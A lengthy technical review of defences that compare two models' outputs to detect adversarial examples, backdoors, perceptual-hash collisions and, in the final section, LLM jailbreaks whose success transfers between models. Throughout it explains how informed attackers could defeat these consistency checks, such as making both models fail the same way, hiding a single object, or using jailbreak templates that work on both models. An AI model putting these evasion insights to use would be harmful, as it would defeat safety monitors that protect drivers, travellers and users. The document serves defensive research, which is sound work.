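Accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops when a model misses objects or reports false ones. The table shows how attacks transferred between one detection model, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and each of the segmentation models. The detection model's accuracy was 30.2 on ordinary images and 0.18 when attacked directly.

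| Segmentation model and backbone | Its accuracy on ordinary images | Its accuracy when the attack targets Faster R-CNN | Accuracy of Faster R-CNN when the attack targets the segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| GCNet, ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| GCNet, ResNet-101 | 20.7 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Mask2Former, transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 | 24.7 |

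Whether the attack transferred depended more on the backbone than on the task. An attack on a detection model's boxes also ruined the outlines from a segmentation model with the same backbone. It did much less damage to a second detection model that had the same type of head but a transformer backbone. That model's accuracy fell from 31.8 to 17.0.

An operator who wanted at least one model to stay correct would therefore choose different backbones. But detection only requires the models' outputs to conflict, and the highest AUC, 99.9%, came from pairs of similar models, in which both had ResNet backbones and heads from the R-CNN family. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and most were above 95%.

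### Why similar pairs did best

Chen and colleagues explain that an attack can make two similar models both fail, but in different ways. For instance, the attack on Faster R-CNN made it detect many objects that weren't there, especially riders and motorcycles. The same images also caused false detections in Mask R-CNN, but far fewer, and with different labels and sizes.

Some made-up figures for a street with ten real objects show how a second failure can lower the score.

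| Situation | Boxes | Outlines | Matches | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models find all ten objects | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Only the detection model fails: it finds six real objects and six false ones | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Both models fail, each with six real objects and six false ones, but only three in common | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Both models fail in the same way | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
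| The detection model misses one stop sign | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |

When only one model fails, the real objects it still finds match those the other model finds. When both fail independently, they find fewer real objects in common, and their false objects don't match.

This explanation depends on the attack being untargeted. The attacker tried to make the output as wrong as possible, and a list of objects can be wrong in a huge number of ways. If the attacker wants a particular false object in a particular place, two models with similar backbones may well both report it. Hiding an object is even more dangerous, because an object can be missing from a list in only one way, so if both models miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree. Chen and colleagues did not report testing either kind of attack separately on their similar pairs.

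The similar pairs also had the advantage of agreeing more on ordinary images, which makes a drop in the score easier to notice. The near-identical speech recogniser in the tests by Zeng and colleagues probably benefited in the same way.

Some of the dissimilar pairs also had a disadvantage unrelated to their backbones, because they included Mask2Former. Mask2Former predicted many objects even on unaltered images, so its outputs often conflicted with those of Faster R-CNN without any attack. The attack was also less effective on Mask2Former, whose accuracy under attack was 2.8, compared with 0.01 for each of the other segmentation models. A low AUC for a pair that includes Mask2Former may therefore reflect its many false objects or the weaker attack as much as the difference in architecture.

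One dissimilar pair, used in the part of the study on more informed attackers, did very well. It seems to be RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, since their accuracy figures match those reported there. The pair's average consistency score was 0.91 on ordinary images, 0.10 when the attack targeted the detection model and 0.06 when it targeted the segmentation model. The attack on the segmentation model transferred only partly, with the detection model keeping 18.2 of its 29.8 points of accuracy, yet the two outputs had almost nothing in common.

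Good detection therefore doesn't require attacks to transfer between the models. The results support choosing two models that agree closely on ordinary images, which similar models tend to do. They give much less support to choosing a pair because attacks transfer between them.

### Attackers who also want agreement

Chen and colleagues tested two attackers with full access to both models. The first tried only to make both outputs wrong, and the second also tried to make them agree.

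| Images | Accuracy of detection model | Accuracy of segmentation model | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both models that also seeks agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

When the attack also sought agreement between the two models, it did slightly less damage, but both models were still almost useless. The consistency score rose to 0.52, well short of the 0.91 for ordinary images. At the strongest setting reported, the AUC for detecting manipulated images was 0.95.

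This result is much better than the 58% to 87% that Han and colleagues measured when an attacker targeted both of their image classifiers. Two classifiers agree if they output the same false label, while these two models have to agree on the place and label of every object. But the comparison is rough, because the attacks and images were different.

The AUC could also fall below 0.95. It dropped further as the attacker gave more weight to agreement, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed attack might lower it more. The test also seems to have used the dissimilar pair rather than one of the similar pairs they recommend. In the linear example from the theory section, an attacker who knows both models needs a smaller push when the models' gradients are more similar. If that also holds for these models, an informed attacker could more easily fool both models in a recommended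 pair in the same way, and the best pair against an unaware attacker could be one of the worst against an informed one.

### What the alarm can miss in traffic

The consistency score gives every object the same weight. In the made-up street with ten objects, hiding the stop sign from the detection model lowers the score only to 0.95, which is above the 0.91 average for ordinary images. A threshold that caught this attack would flag most ordinary images too. An attacker who changes one important object in a busy street could therefore go unnoticed, although Chen and colleagues state that their method works wherever in the image the attack is. Checking each unmatched object separately, and giving more weight to signs and pedestrians, might help.

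They tried one attack of this kind on a road. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the detection model and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detection model failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the system logged an alarm in real time. The alarm wasn't connected to the car's driving functions. The test shows that a printed attack can make the models disagree, but one sign isn't enough to establish a detection rate, and they didn't report the number of false alarms on ordinary roads.

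False alarms matter more in a car than in most other uses. The system processes 20 images a second, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. The study reports AUCs, which don't show how many attacks the system would catch at the far lower false-positive rate a driver could tolerate.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with RobustDet, a 2022 detection model designed to resist attack, and reported "detection rates" of 99.9% for their own method and 19% for RobustDet. These rates measure different things, since the first is the share of attacked images that raised an alarm and the second is the share on which RobustDet still output roughly the right objects. An alarm warns the car that something is wrong but doesn't locate the objects. RobustDet raised accuracy under attack from 0.18 to 6.2, but lowered it from 30.2 to 19.8 on ordinary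 images. The computing requirements are easier to compare. The pair of models took up 350 megabytes and ran at 20 images a second, while RobustDet took up 643 megabytes and ran at 11.

All the main tests used one family of attack, one image collection and two closely related tasks. Other tasks need a different way of measuring consistency, because their outputs may not contain objects to match.

### Comparing the edges of objects and distances

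*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had earlier compared two outputs with no objects in common. Its network labels every pixel with a class, such as road or car, and also estimates how far away each pixel is. Both outputs should change sharply at the edge of a car, where the image usually changes too.

The detector extracts an edge map from each of the image, the class labels and the distances, and measures how similar each pair is. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities are below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make the three edge maps agree better on ordinary images. This raised the average detection rate over six strengths of a simple one-step attack from 70% to 75% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Better agreement on ordinary images therefore helped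 here too, even though the backbone stayed the same.

The next table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate. KITTI is another collection of driving images. The attacks took many small steps and targeted the class labels.

| Attack strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

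At the lowest strength, the detector flagged attacked KITTI images about as often as ordinary ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of strength 4 or less could badly mislead the network undetected. They suggest making the network resistant to weak attacks and using the detector for strong ones.

Random noise set off the detector about as often as an attack did. On KITTI, it flagged 49% of images with Gaussian noise of strength 4 and 96% at strength 8. The detector seems to respond to anything that degrades the outputs, so a grainy image at night might also set it off. Comparing the two outputs with each other contributed little. On Cityscapes, the average detection rate was 73% when only the distances were checked against the image, and 75% with the full method.

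Klingner and colleagues then let the attacker target both tasks and the edge check together. Detection hardly changed: on KITTI at strength 8, it was 74% when the attack ignored the check and 76% or 77% when it tried to evade it. Their conclusion that even an attacker with full knowledge can't fool the detector goes too far. Giving edges a hundred times more weight in the attack had almost no effect on the result, which may mean that this particular attack was bad at controlling them. Chen and colleagues tried a similar attack on boxes and outlines, and it did raise agreement.

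### Whether extra tasks make a network harder to fool

To explain why their informed attack failed, Klingner and colleagues cite *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which argues that attacks get harder as the number of tasks they target increases. For small changes, if a network does *M* equally weighted tasks and every pair of their gradients has correlation *c*, the theory makes the network's vulnerability proportional to

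√((1 + (*M* − 1)*c*)/*M*)

This is the inverse of the theory section's formula for the push needed to fool several linear models, so extra tasks add little protection if their gradients are closely related. Tasks that share a backbone share most of their calculations, so their gradients may often be related.

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim on 935 combinations of tasks. It held for attacks that limit the total change to an image, but not reliably for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the kind used in most of the tests above, or for changes larger than 4/255. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks with the larger ResNet backbones were more vulnerable than networks trained on that task alone.

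A combination's vulnerability depended on how vulnerable each task was, not on the number of tasks. In the four combinations that Ghamizi and colleagues examined step by step, most of the added vulnerability came from segmentation.

In a network that estimated distances and also did segmentation, giving the tasks different weights during training reduced the damage from a standard attack but not from a stronger one. The standard attack increased the average distance error by 574% with equal weights and by only 125% with adjusted weights. Under the stronger attack, which adapts its step size, the error increased by 1,717% with equal weights and 1,827% with adjusted weights.

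These experiments measured resistance, and two vulnerable tasks can still expose an attack if they fail differently. But the results weaken the argument that an attacker will struggle to control the outputs simply because there are several. Ghamizi and colleagues also found that the vulnerability of a combination of tasks on a small backbone had a correlation of 0.94 with its vulnerability on a larger one, so an operator could use less compute by screening combinations on a small network first.

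### Comparing one moment with the next

A car can also compare a model's current output with its output a moment earlier. This needs no second model, and it can expose an attack that makes every object vanish, which comparing two models can miss if both are fooled.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares a detection model's outputs on BDD100K video frames half a second apart. The attack uses a printed-style patch that suppresses all detections. The system caught 95% of frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a small one. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 19% of clean frames. Mu considers this acceptable because an alarm only triggers a second step, which looks for the patch and covers it. With both steps, accuracy rose from 22 to 36 on attacked frames and fell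 from 46 to 44 on clean ones.

The method relies on the earlier frame being clean. In the test, patches appeared suddenly partway through a video, but a patch on a real road sign would look small at first and larger as the car approached. If the system missed it while it was small, it would store the affected outputs as clean and compare later frames with them, so there might never be a sudden change to detect.

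*Temporal consistency* has also been used to check data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker can send false pulses that make a vehicle appear where there is none. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses earlier frames to predict where each object should be and flags any that appear elsewhere. It detected 91% of fake vehicles that appeared in a single frame. A fake vehicle that moved plausibly over many frames would be harder to catch this way.

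### Comparing cameras and lidar

Another approach is to compare cameras with overlapping views. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect inconsistencies between three cameras and between successive frames. It labels each moment as ordinary or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or false objects added to the digital image. They report that it detected these attacks better than existing methods and with less computation. But they trained it on the same three attacks, so it may partly have learned to recognise blur and stripes instead of inconsistency. Interference that affects all three cameras alike might also leave their images consistent.

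The same study shows why having several sensors isn't enough. Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras of two simulated driving systems, yet the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. Both systems merge their inputs into one driving decision without checking the camera image against the other sensors, so a false image can influence that decision.

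A more accurate lidar model isn't necessarily a better check either. *ATLAS* (2026) tested many lidar models, including some that use several frames or add camera images, against attacks that inject or remove laser points. Models that did better on ordinary data were more robust to removed points but more vulnerable to injected ones. Upgrading the lidar model could therefore make fake vehicles harder to catch.

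Comparing a camera with lidar is a stronger check than comparing two models on one image, because the attacker has to fool two physical sensors, but it isn't conclusive. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that presents both sensors with the same false object in the same place. Over 400 KITTI scenes, it succeeded 85.5% of the time against PointPillars, which finds objects from lidar data alone. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a separate camera model would also report the false object, as an attacker would need it to do to pass a camera-lidar comparison.

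## Face recognition and image matching: comparing models that output fingerprints

A face recogniser at a border has never seen most travellers before, so it can't have a label for each of them. It instead outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint of the face. The system compares this embedding with one from a stored photograph, such as the traveller's passport photo, and accepts the traveller if the two are close enough. Systems that search for copies of known images work similarly. Checking one of these models against another takes an extra step, because two models usually produce very different fingerprints for the same picture.

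### Translating embeddings

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, give an example of the attack they want to detect. A face recogniser with a backdoor computed a distance of 1.32 between photographs of two actors, Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. When Lee's photograph contained the backdoor trigger, the distance fell to 0.19, low enough for a system that accepts any distance below 0.25 to mistake Lee for Atkinson.

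A second recogniser without the backdoor should still recognise Lee, but the operator can't compare the two embeddings directly, because each network learns its own axes during training and the embeddings may differ in length.

Suppose two models each represent a face as an embedding of two numbers, and the second model's axes are a quarter turn away from the first's. For the same face, the first model outputs (0.8, 0.6) and the second outputs (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these embeddings is 0, as if they belonged to unrelated people. Rotating the first embedding by a quarter turn gives (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine becomes 1. Now suppose a trigger makes the first model output the victim's embedding, (0.6, −0.8). The same rotation gives (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with the second model's unchanged output is 0, which exposes the attack.

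Real embeddings have far more numbers, so Unnervik and colleagues learn the translation from examples. If *e* is the embedding from one model (the probe) and *r* is the embedding from the other (the reference), then

*e′* = *We* + *c*

score = (*e′* · *r*) / (‖*e′*‖ ‖*r*‖)

where *W* is a table of weights and *c* is a list of constants. The score is the cosine between the translated embedding and the reference embedding. The detector raises an alarm when it is too low, so 1 minus the score is the disagreement score.

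To train the translation, they gave the same photographs to both models and adjusted *W* and *c* to raise the score, without needing to know who was in the photographs. About 13,000 photographs were enough, and training took seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Such a simple translation works because, as earlier research had found, a linear formula can often approximately convert one network's embeddings into those of another network that does a similar job.

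### Pairs with one or two backdoored models

Unnervik and colleagues used two face recognisers. They trained FaceNet on nearly 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people, with and without backdoors, and downloaded a pretrained InsightFace. Each backdoor let one particular impostor pass as one particular victim. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face. The small trigger was hard to plant and worked only 39% of the time on average, compared with 99% for the large one. They therefore kept only networks in which the attack worked at least 80% of the time and ordinary accuracy stayed high. This left 23 networks with the large trigger and 6 with the small one.

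The table shows the share of attacks that each type of pair missed. The percentages in the headings are the false-positive rates used to set the threshold.

| Reference model | Probe model | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
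| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | FaceNet with a different backdoor | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

Even a 1% false-positive rate might be too high for a busy border crossing. At 0.1%, the model pairs missed between 14% and 91% of attacks.

A backdoored FaceNet and a clean FaceNet made a much better pair than FaceNet and InsightFace. Unnervik and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it fits the results from driving perception, where models that agreed closely on ordinary images made the best pairs. Using similar models is also less risky for detecting backdoors, because a backdoor planted in one network doesn't transfer to another as an adversarial example can. Unnervik and colleagues suggest that their method could also detect adversarial examples, but they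 didn't test this, and a pair of near-identical networks might be a poor choice for that task.

The method even worked when both models had backdoors, because each trigger fooled only one of them. To evade it, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger, impostor and victim in both models. Unnervik and colleagues consider this difficult because an operator can get the models from different suppliers. But they also list contaminated training data as a source of backdoors, and two suppliers who used the same contaminated data could end up with the same backdoor.

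Some of the detections may not have been caused by a backdoor. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean models flagged between 13% and 31% of the photographs containing a trigger, although the trigger had no special effect on these models. The models may have disagreed because the trigger covered part of the face, in which case a plaster or a scarf could have the same effect. The thresholds also came from a different collection of photographs, which may have made them less reliable.

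As with any pair, an alarm doesn't show which model is wrong. But here it gives the operator a candidate identity from each model, and one of the two should be the victim.

### BaDExpert: agreement as the alarm

An operator who has only one model, and suspects that it contains a backdoor, can make the auxiliary models from the suspect model itself. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, do this for image classifiers. One of their auxiliary models is supposed to give the same wrong answer as the suspect model on attacked images and to disagree with it on all others, so agreement raises the alarm. The method works as follows:

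1. Copy the suspect model and collect a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main tests.
2. Give every image a wrong label and gently fine-tune the copy on them. The copy soon forgets how to classify ordinary images but keeps the backdoor. This copy is the "backdoor expert".
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same images with their correct labels. This weakens the backdoor and keeps most of the normal behaviour.
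4. For each new image, take the suspect model's label *y* and compute the ratio

   score = (correctly tuned copy's confidence in *y*) / (backdoor expert's confidence in *y*)

5. Reject the image if the score is below a threshold.

Suppose the suspect model labels a clean photograph "cat". The correctly tuned copy might give "cat" a confidence of 0.90 and the backdoor expert 0.05, for a score of 0.90/0.05 = 18. With the trigger added, the suspect model outputs "dog". The correctly tuned copy might give "dog" 0.20 and the backdoor expert 0.95, for a score of 0.21. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no test could separate clean images from triggered ones better than this ratio if both confidences were accurate probabilities. Real confidences are less accurate, so Xie and colleagues adjust the rule slightly.

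The method relies on the backdoor surviving training with wrong labels. Xie and colleagues found that it did across many attacks and network designs. A likely reason is that the mislabelled images don't contain the trigger, so the training has little direct effect on how the model responds to it.

On CIFAR-10, BaDExpert had an average AUC of 99.0% across twelve kinds of backdoor attack, with a minimum of 96.1%. The best of the four other detectors tested averaged 83.5%. BaDExpert cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%. It rarely rejected ordinary images, so the share that the system accepted and classified correctly fell only from 93.2% to 92.3%. On ImageNet, its AUC was at least 99.9%.

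The usual disagreement check contributed a lot to this. Against one attack, the correctly tuned copy alone had an AUC above 95% when the operator had more than 1,000 clean images, but below 90% with fewer. The backdoor expert alone stayed at about 95%, so checking for agreement helps most when clean images are scarce.

Xie and colleagues also tested seven attacks that might evade the detector. Some tied the backdoor to the model's normal behaviour, so that erasing one would damage the other, but the AUC was at least 95.5%. The most effective attack used a trigger chosen to have little effect on the backdoor expert. It lowered the AUC to 87.0%, but the altered trigger also fooled the suspect model less often (73.5% of the time).

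With BaDExpert, the operator doesn't need a second supplier but does need access to the model's weights and some labelled images. The method also relies on deliberately wrong labels, so it would have to be adapted before it could protect a face recogniser that outputs only embeddings.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a much shorter fingerprint, usually a fixed number of bits. Resizing or compressing a picture should leave its hash the same or nearly the same, while a different picture should have a different hash. Online services use these hashes to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse.

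Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how Apple's version, NeuralHash, works. A neural network turns the picture into an embedding of 128 numbers, which the system treats as a point in space. Ninety-six fixed planes cut through this space, and each bit of the hash records the side of one plane on which the point lies:

bit *i* = 1 if *bᵢ* · *z* > 0, and 0 otherwise

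Here *z* is the embedding and *bᵢ* is a list of 128 numbers that defines plane *i*. Similar pictures have embeddings close together, so few planes separate them and their hashes are nearly the same.

Reducing a picture to 96 bits discards most of its content, so very different pictures can have the same hash. This is called a collision, and an attacker can create one by altering a harmless picture until its hash matches that of an abuse image. A system that relied on the hash alone could then report an innocent person.

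### Apple's second hash

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, August 2021) describes how Apple planned to use NeuralHash. A user's device would compare the hash of each photograph being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, with an encrypted database of hashes of known abuse images. Neither the device nor Apple would learn the result until the account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.

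Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found 3 false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, even someone with five million photographs would have only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of reaching a threshold of 30 matches. But the calculation doesn't cover an attacker, who could plant 30 altered pictures in someone's account.

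The plan therefore included a second, independent perceptual hash. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would apply this hash to low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. Apple said it was meant to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. Apple's staff would look at the copies only if the second hash confirmed the match, and would report the user only if they saw abuse.

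In this design, the user is cleared if the two models disagree, and a person reviews the case if they agree. The system computes the second hash only for pictures that NeuralHash has already matched, so the second hash can't catch abuse images that someone has altered to avoid a match. In tests on 10,000 harmless photographs, Struppek and colleagues changed the hash of every one, usually with alterations that people could hardly see.

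### The collisions

NeuralHash was part of Apple's operating systems, so anyone with a suitable device could extract it. OSnews reported that a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a reconstructed version online that month, and that another programmer, Cory Cornelius, soon produced two different images with the same hash.

Struppek and colleagues then measured how easily they could create collisions. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the database of abuse images. They altered 10,000 other photographs and gave 90.8% of them exactly the same hash as one of the dog pictures. The changes were often hard to notice, though some photographs had conspicuous patches of colour.

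Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that it had never meant NeuralHash to be secret, according to 9to5Mac. It also pointed to the second hash, which it had not made public. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a news report saying that an attacker would also need hashes from the database, which Apple kept encrypted, and would have to get more than 30 colliding images onto the victim's phone. Educated Guesswork replies that anyone who already has an image from the database can compute its hash, and adds that Apple had not mentioned the second hash when it first announced the plan.

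### How much secrecy helps

If the second hash stays secret, an attacker can only try transfer attacks computed on NeuralHash or other hashes they can get. The altered picture must also match a particular stored picture under both hashes, which is harder than causing just any error. Struppek and colleagues accept that a hidden hash on the server would make collision attacks less effective, but they add that the provider would then need to be able to see users' pictures, which weakens the promise of privacy.

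A second hash could fail even if nobody outside Apple ever saw it. Dolhansky and Canton-Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, report that an attacker can create collisions without knowing the details of a particular hash, and that these collisions can transfer to other network designs and hash lengths.

A secret hash can also leak. Microsoft has never published the algorithm behind PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash for finding abuse images, but researchers can run it using leaked code. Apple would probably have had to share its second hash with child-safety organisations, because it did not have the abuse images and relied on those organisations to compute the database of NeuralHash values.

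Protection also depends on how many matches the second hash must confirm, which Apple did not specify. Suppose an attacker plants 30 altered pictures and each has a 5% chance of also fooling the second hash. If these chances are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one picture gets through, but almost no chance that all 30 do.

Finally, secrecy makes the system harder to check. Apple repeatedly offered the code on users' devices for inspection as evidence that the system would work as promised. But outside researchers could not inspect the second hash this way, so they had to trust that it was independent of the first.

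### Two hashes that both struggle with faces

Independence matters even without an attacker, because two hash functions could produce collisions on the same ordinary pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on unaltered photographs. With 96 unbiased and independent bits, the first collision should appear after about 280 trillion pictures. In a set of 202,599 celebrity face photographs, the first NeuralHash collision between pictures that looked different appeared after about 70,000. They found 12 such collisions in the set, and far more when they blurred the photographs.

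Faces resemble one another, so NeuralHash uses its bits inefficiently on them. For 30 of the 96 bits, more than 65% of the faces had the same value, and many bits tended to change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash separates faces only about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash. About 6 in 10,000 other face photographs would then match one in a database of a million such faces by chance, whereas Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. A person with 50,000 face photographs could expect about 30 false matches.

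That example probably exaggerates the danger. Celebrity portraits are unusually alike, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to real abuse images. Apple's figure of 3 false matches in 100 million came from a test against the real database. But their results show that the rate of false matches can vary widely with what a person photographs, which a single average doesn't show.

PhotoDNA also produced false matches on faces, despite using 1,152 bits. It compares the distance between two hashes with a threshold, and it matched one pair of different-looking faces at a strict threshold and 32 pairs at a looser one. Neither hash had any such collisions in a set of pictures without people. This resembles Knight and Leveson's result for software, where separately written programs tended to fail on the same hard inputs. However, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested each hash separately and did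 not report whether both falsely matched the same pairs of faces, which an operator would need to know to judge how well one hash can check the other.

An extra hash can also reject genuine matches. At the strict threshold, PhotoDNA failed to match at least 24% of the pairs that looked the same to people. The loosest threshold that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel examined in detail reduced this to about 18%, but produced 32 times as many false matches. A second hash would probably reject a smaller share of the pairs that NeuralHash had already matched, since those should be especially similar.

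Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) later concluded in *Squint Hard Enough* that existing perceptual hashes are probably not robust enough to run on users' devices. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, although the company hasn't disclosed what the hash now does. Apple reproduced their collisions and told them it was looking for solutions. The second hash never became public, and apparently no one has published a test of whether it would have rejected the altered pictures.

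## Language models: comparing answers and sharing errors

Two face recognisers give different numbers for the same face, but a simple formula can convert one set of numbers into the other. Language models are harder to compare because they answer in free text, and a question can have many good answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, one model may reply "Canberra" and another may write a paragraph about the city. Comparing the words would raise an alarm on nearly every prompt, so the operator first has to decide what counts as a conflict.

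### What to compare

An operator can reduce each answer to a property with few possible values, such as whether the model refused, which label it chose or which action it took. This ignores differences in wording but requires a judge to identify the property, and the judge can be wrong. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used two judges to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The first looked for any of 30 refusal phrases. The second, a language model, gave lower success rates, although the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.86 across 79 models. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a detector on the words in models' answers. It misclassified one polite refusal as a successful jailbreak, apparently because the refusal introduced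 a list of helpful resources with the words "here are".

The operator can also compare meaning by embedding each answer and taking the cosine similarity of the embeddings. This can reveal conflicts that nobody thought to look for, but it also picks up harmless differences, such as those between two short stories written by models that aren't under attack.

### Different models on one prompt

In the most direct design, the operator sends each prompt to two models and raises an alarm if one complies and the other refuses. The models could also be guard models, which only label prompts or answers as safe or harmful. A brief search found no published tests of such a detector, so its detection and false-positive rates have to be guessed from related work.

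As in malware detection, there are only two possible outcomes, so the comparison exposes a successful jailbreak only if the auxiliary model refuses. Luo and Gowda note that hostile prompts often transfer between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' weaknesses overlap. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, with a different random seed each time. They then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which produced 150 small models with about a billion weights each. Every model answered each jailbreak prompt 20 times, and the researchers compared the models' non-refusal rates prompt by prompt.

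The last column below is a rough estimate of what these correlations would mean for a detector if each model complied with 10% of the jailbreaks and always reacted to a given prompt in the same way. The auxiliary model then refuses a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) of the prompts that break the primary model, where *r* is the correlation and *p* is the share of jailbreaks each model complies with.

| Main difference between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Estimated share of successful jailbreaks exposed |
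|---|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 | 1% |
| Seed of the pretraining | 0.811 | 17% |
| Recipe for the pretraining data | 0.779 | 20% |

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights would be nearly useless as a pair. Pretraining the second model separately helps much more, and also changing the data recipe adds little. Chang and colleagues emphasise the differences between runs. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of pairs when pretraining was repeated, compared with 67% when only safety training was repeated. But an attacker only needs a template that works on both models, and a correlation of about 0.8 suggests that such templates are common.

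These were small models with identical safety training. Models from different companies have different safety training, so their errors might overlap less. However, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in English and Spanish, and found that the prompt explained more of the variation in harmful output than the model did. Some model families were still consistently safer than others, so an auxiliary model that resists far more attacks than the primary one would expose more of them than the table suggests.

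False alarms could be a problem too, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In one test by Helm and colleagues, models complied with only 73% of 100 harmless prompts, according to the judge that looks for refusal phrases. If two models refused 27% of such prompts independently, they would conflict on 39% of them. But they would probably refuse many of the same prompts, and so conflict less often. Everyday prompts should also cause fewer refusals than prompts from a safety test.

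### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly on multiple-choice questions, where two answers either match or don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, if models chose at random |
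|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second matched more often than random choice would predict. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably match more often than random choice predicts. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The leaderboards contain no attacks, so the figures measure shared errors on ordinary inputs.

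Using several models helps less when their judgments are correlated. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement may not all have been error.

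### Adjusting for chance

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Let *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) be the two models' confidence in option *o*, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be their average confidence in the correct option. Then

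observed agreement = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*), summed over the options

chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

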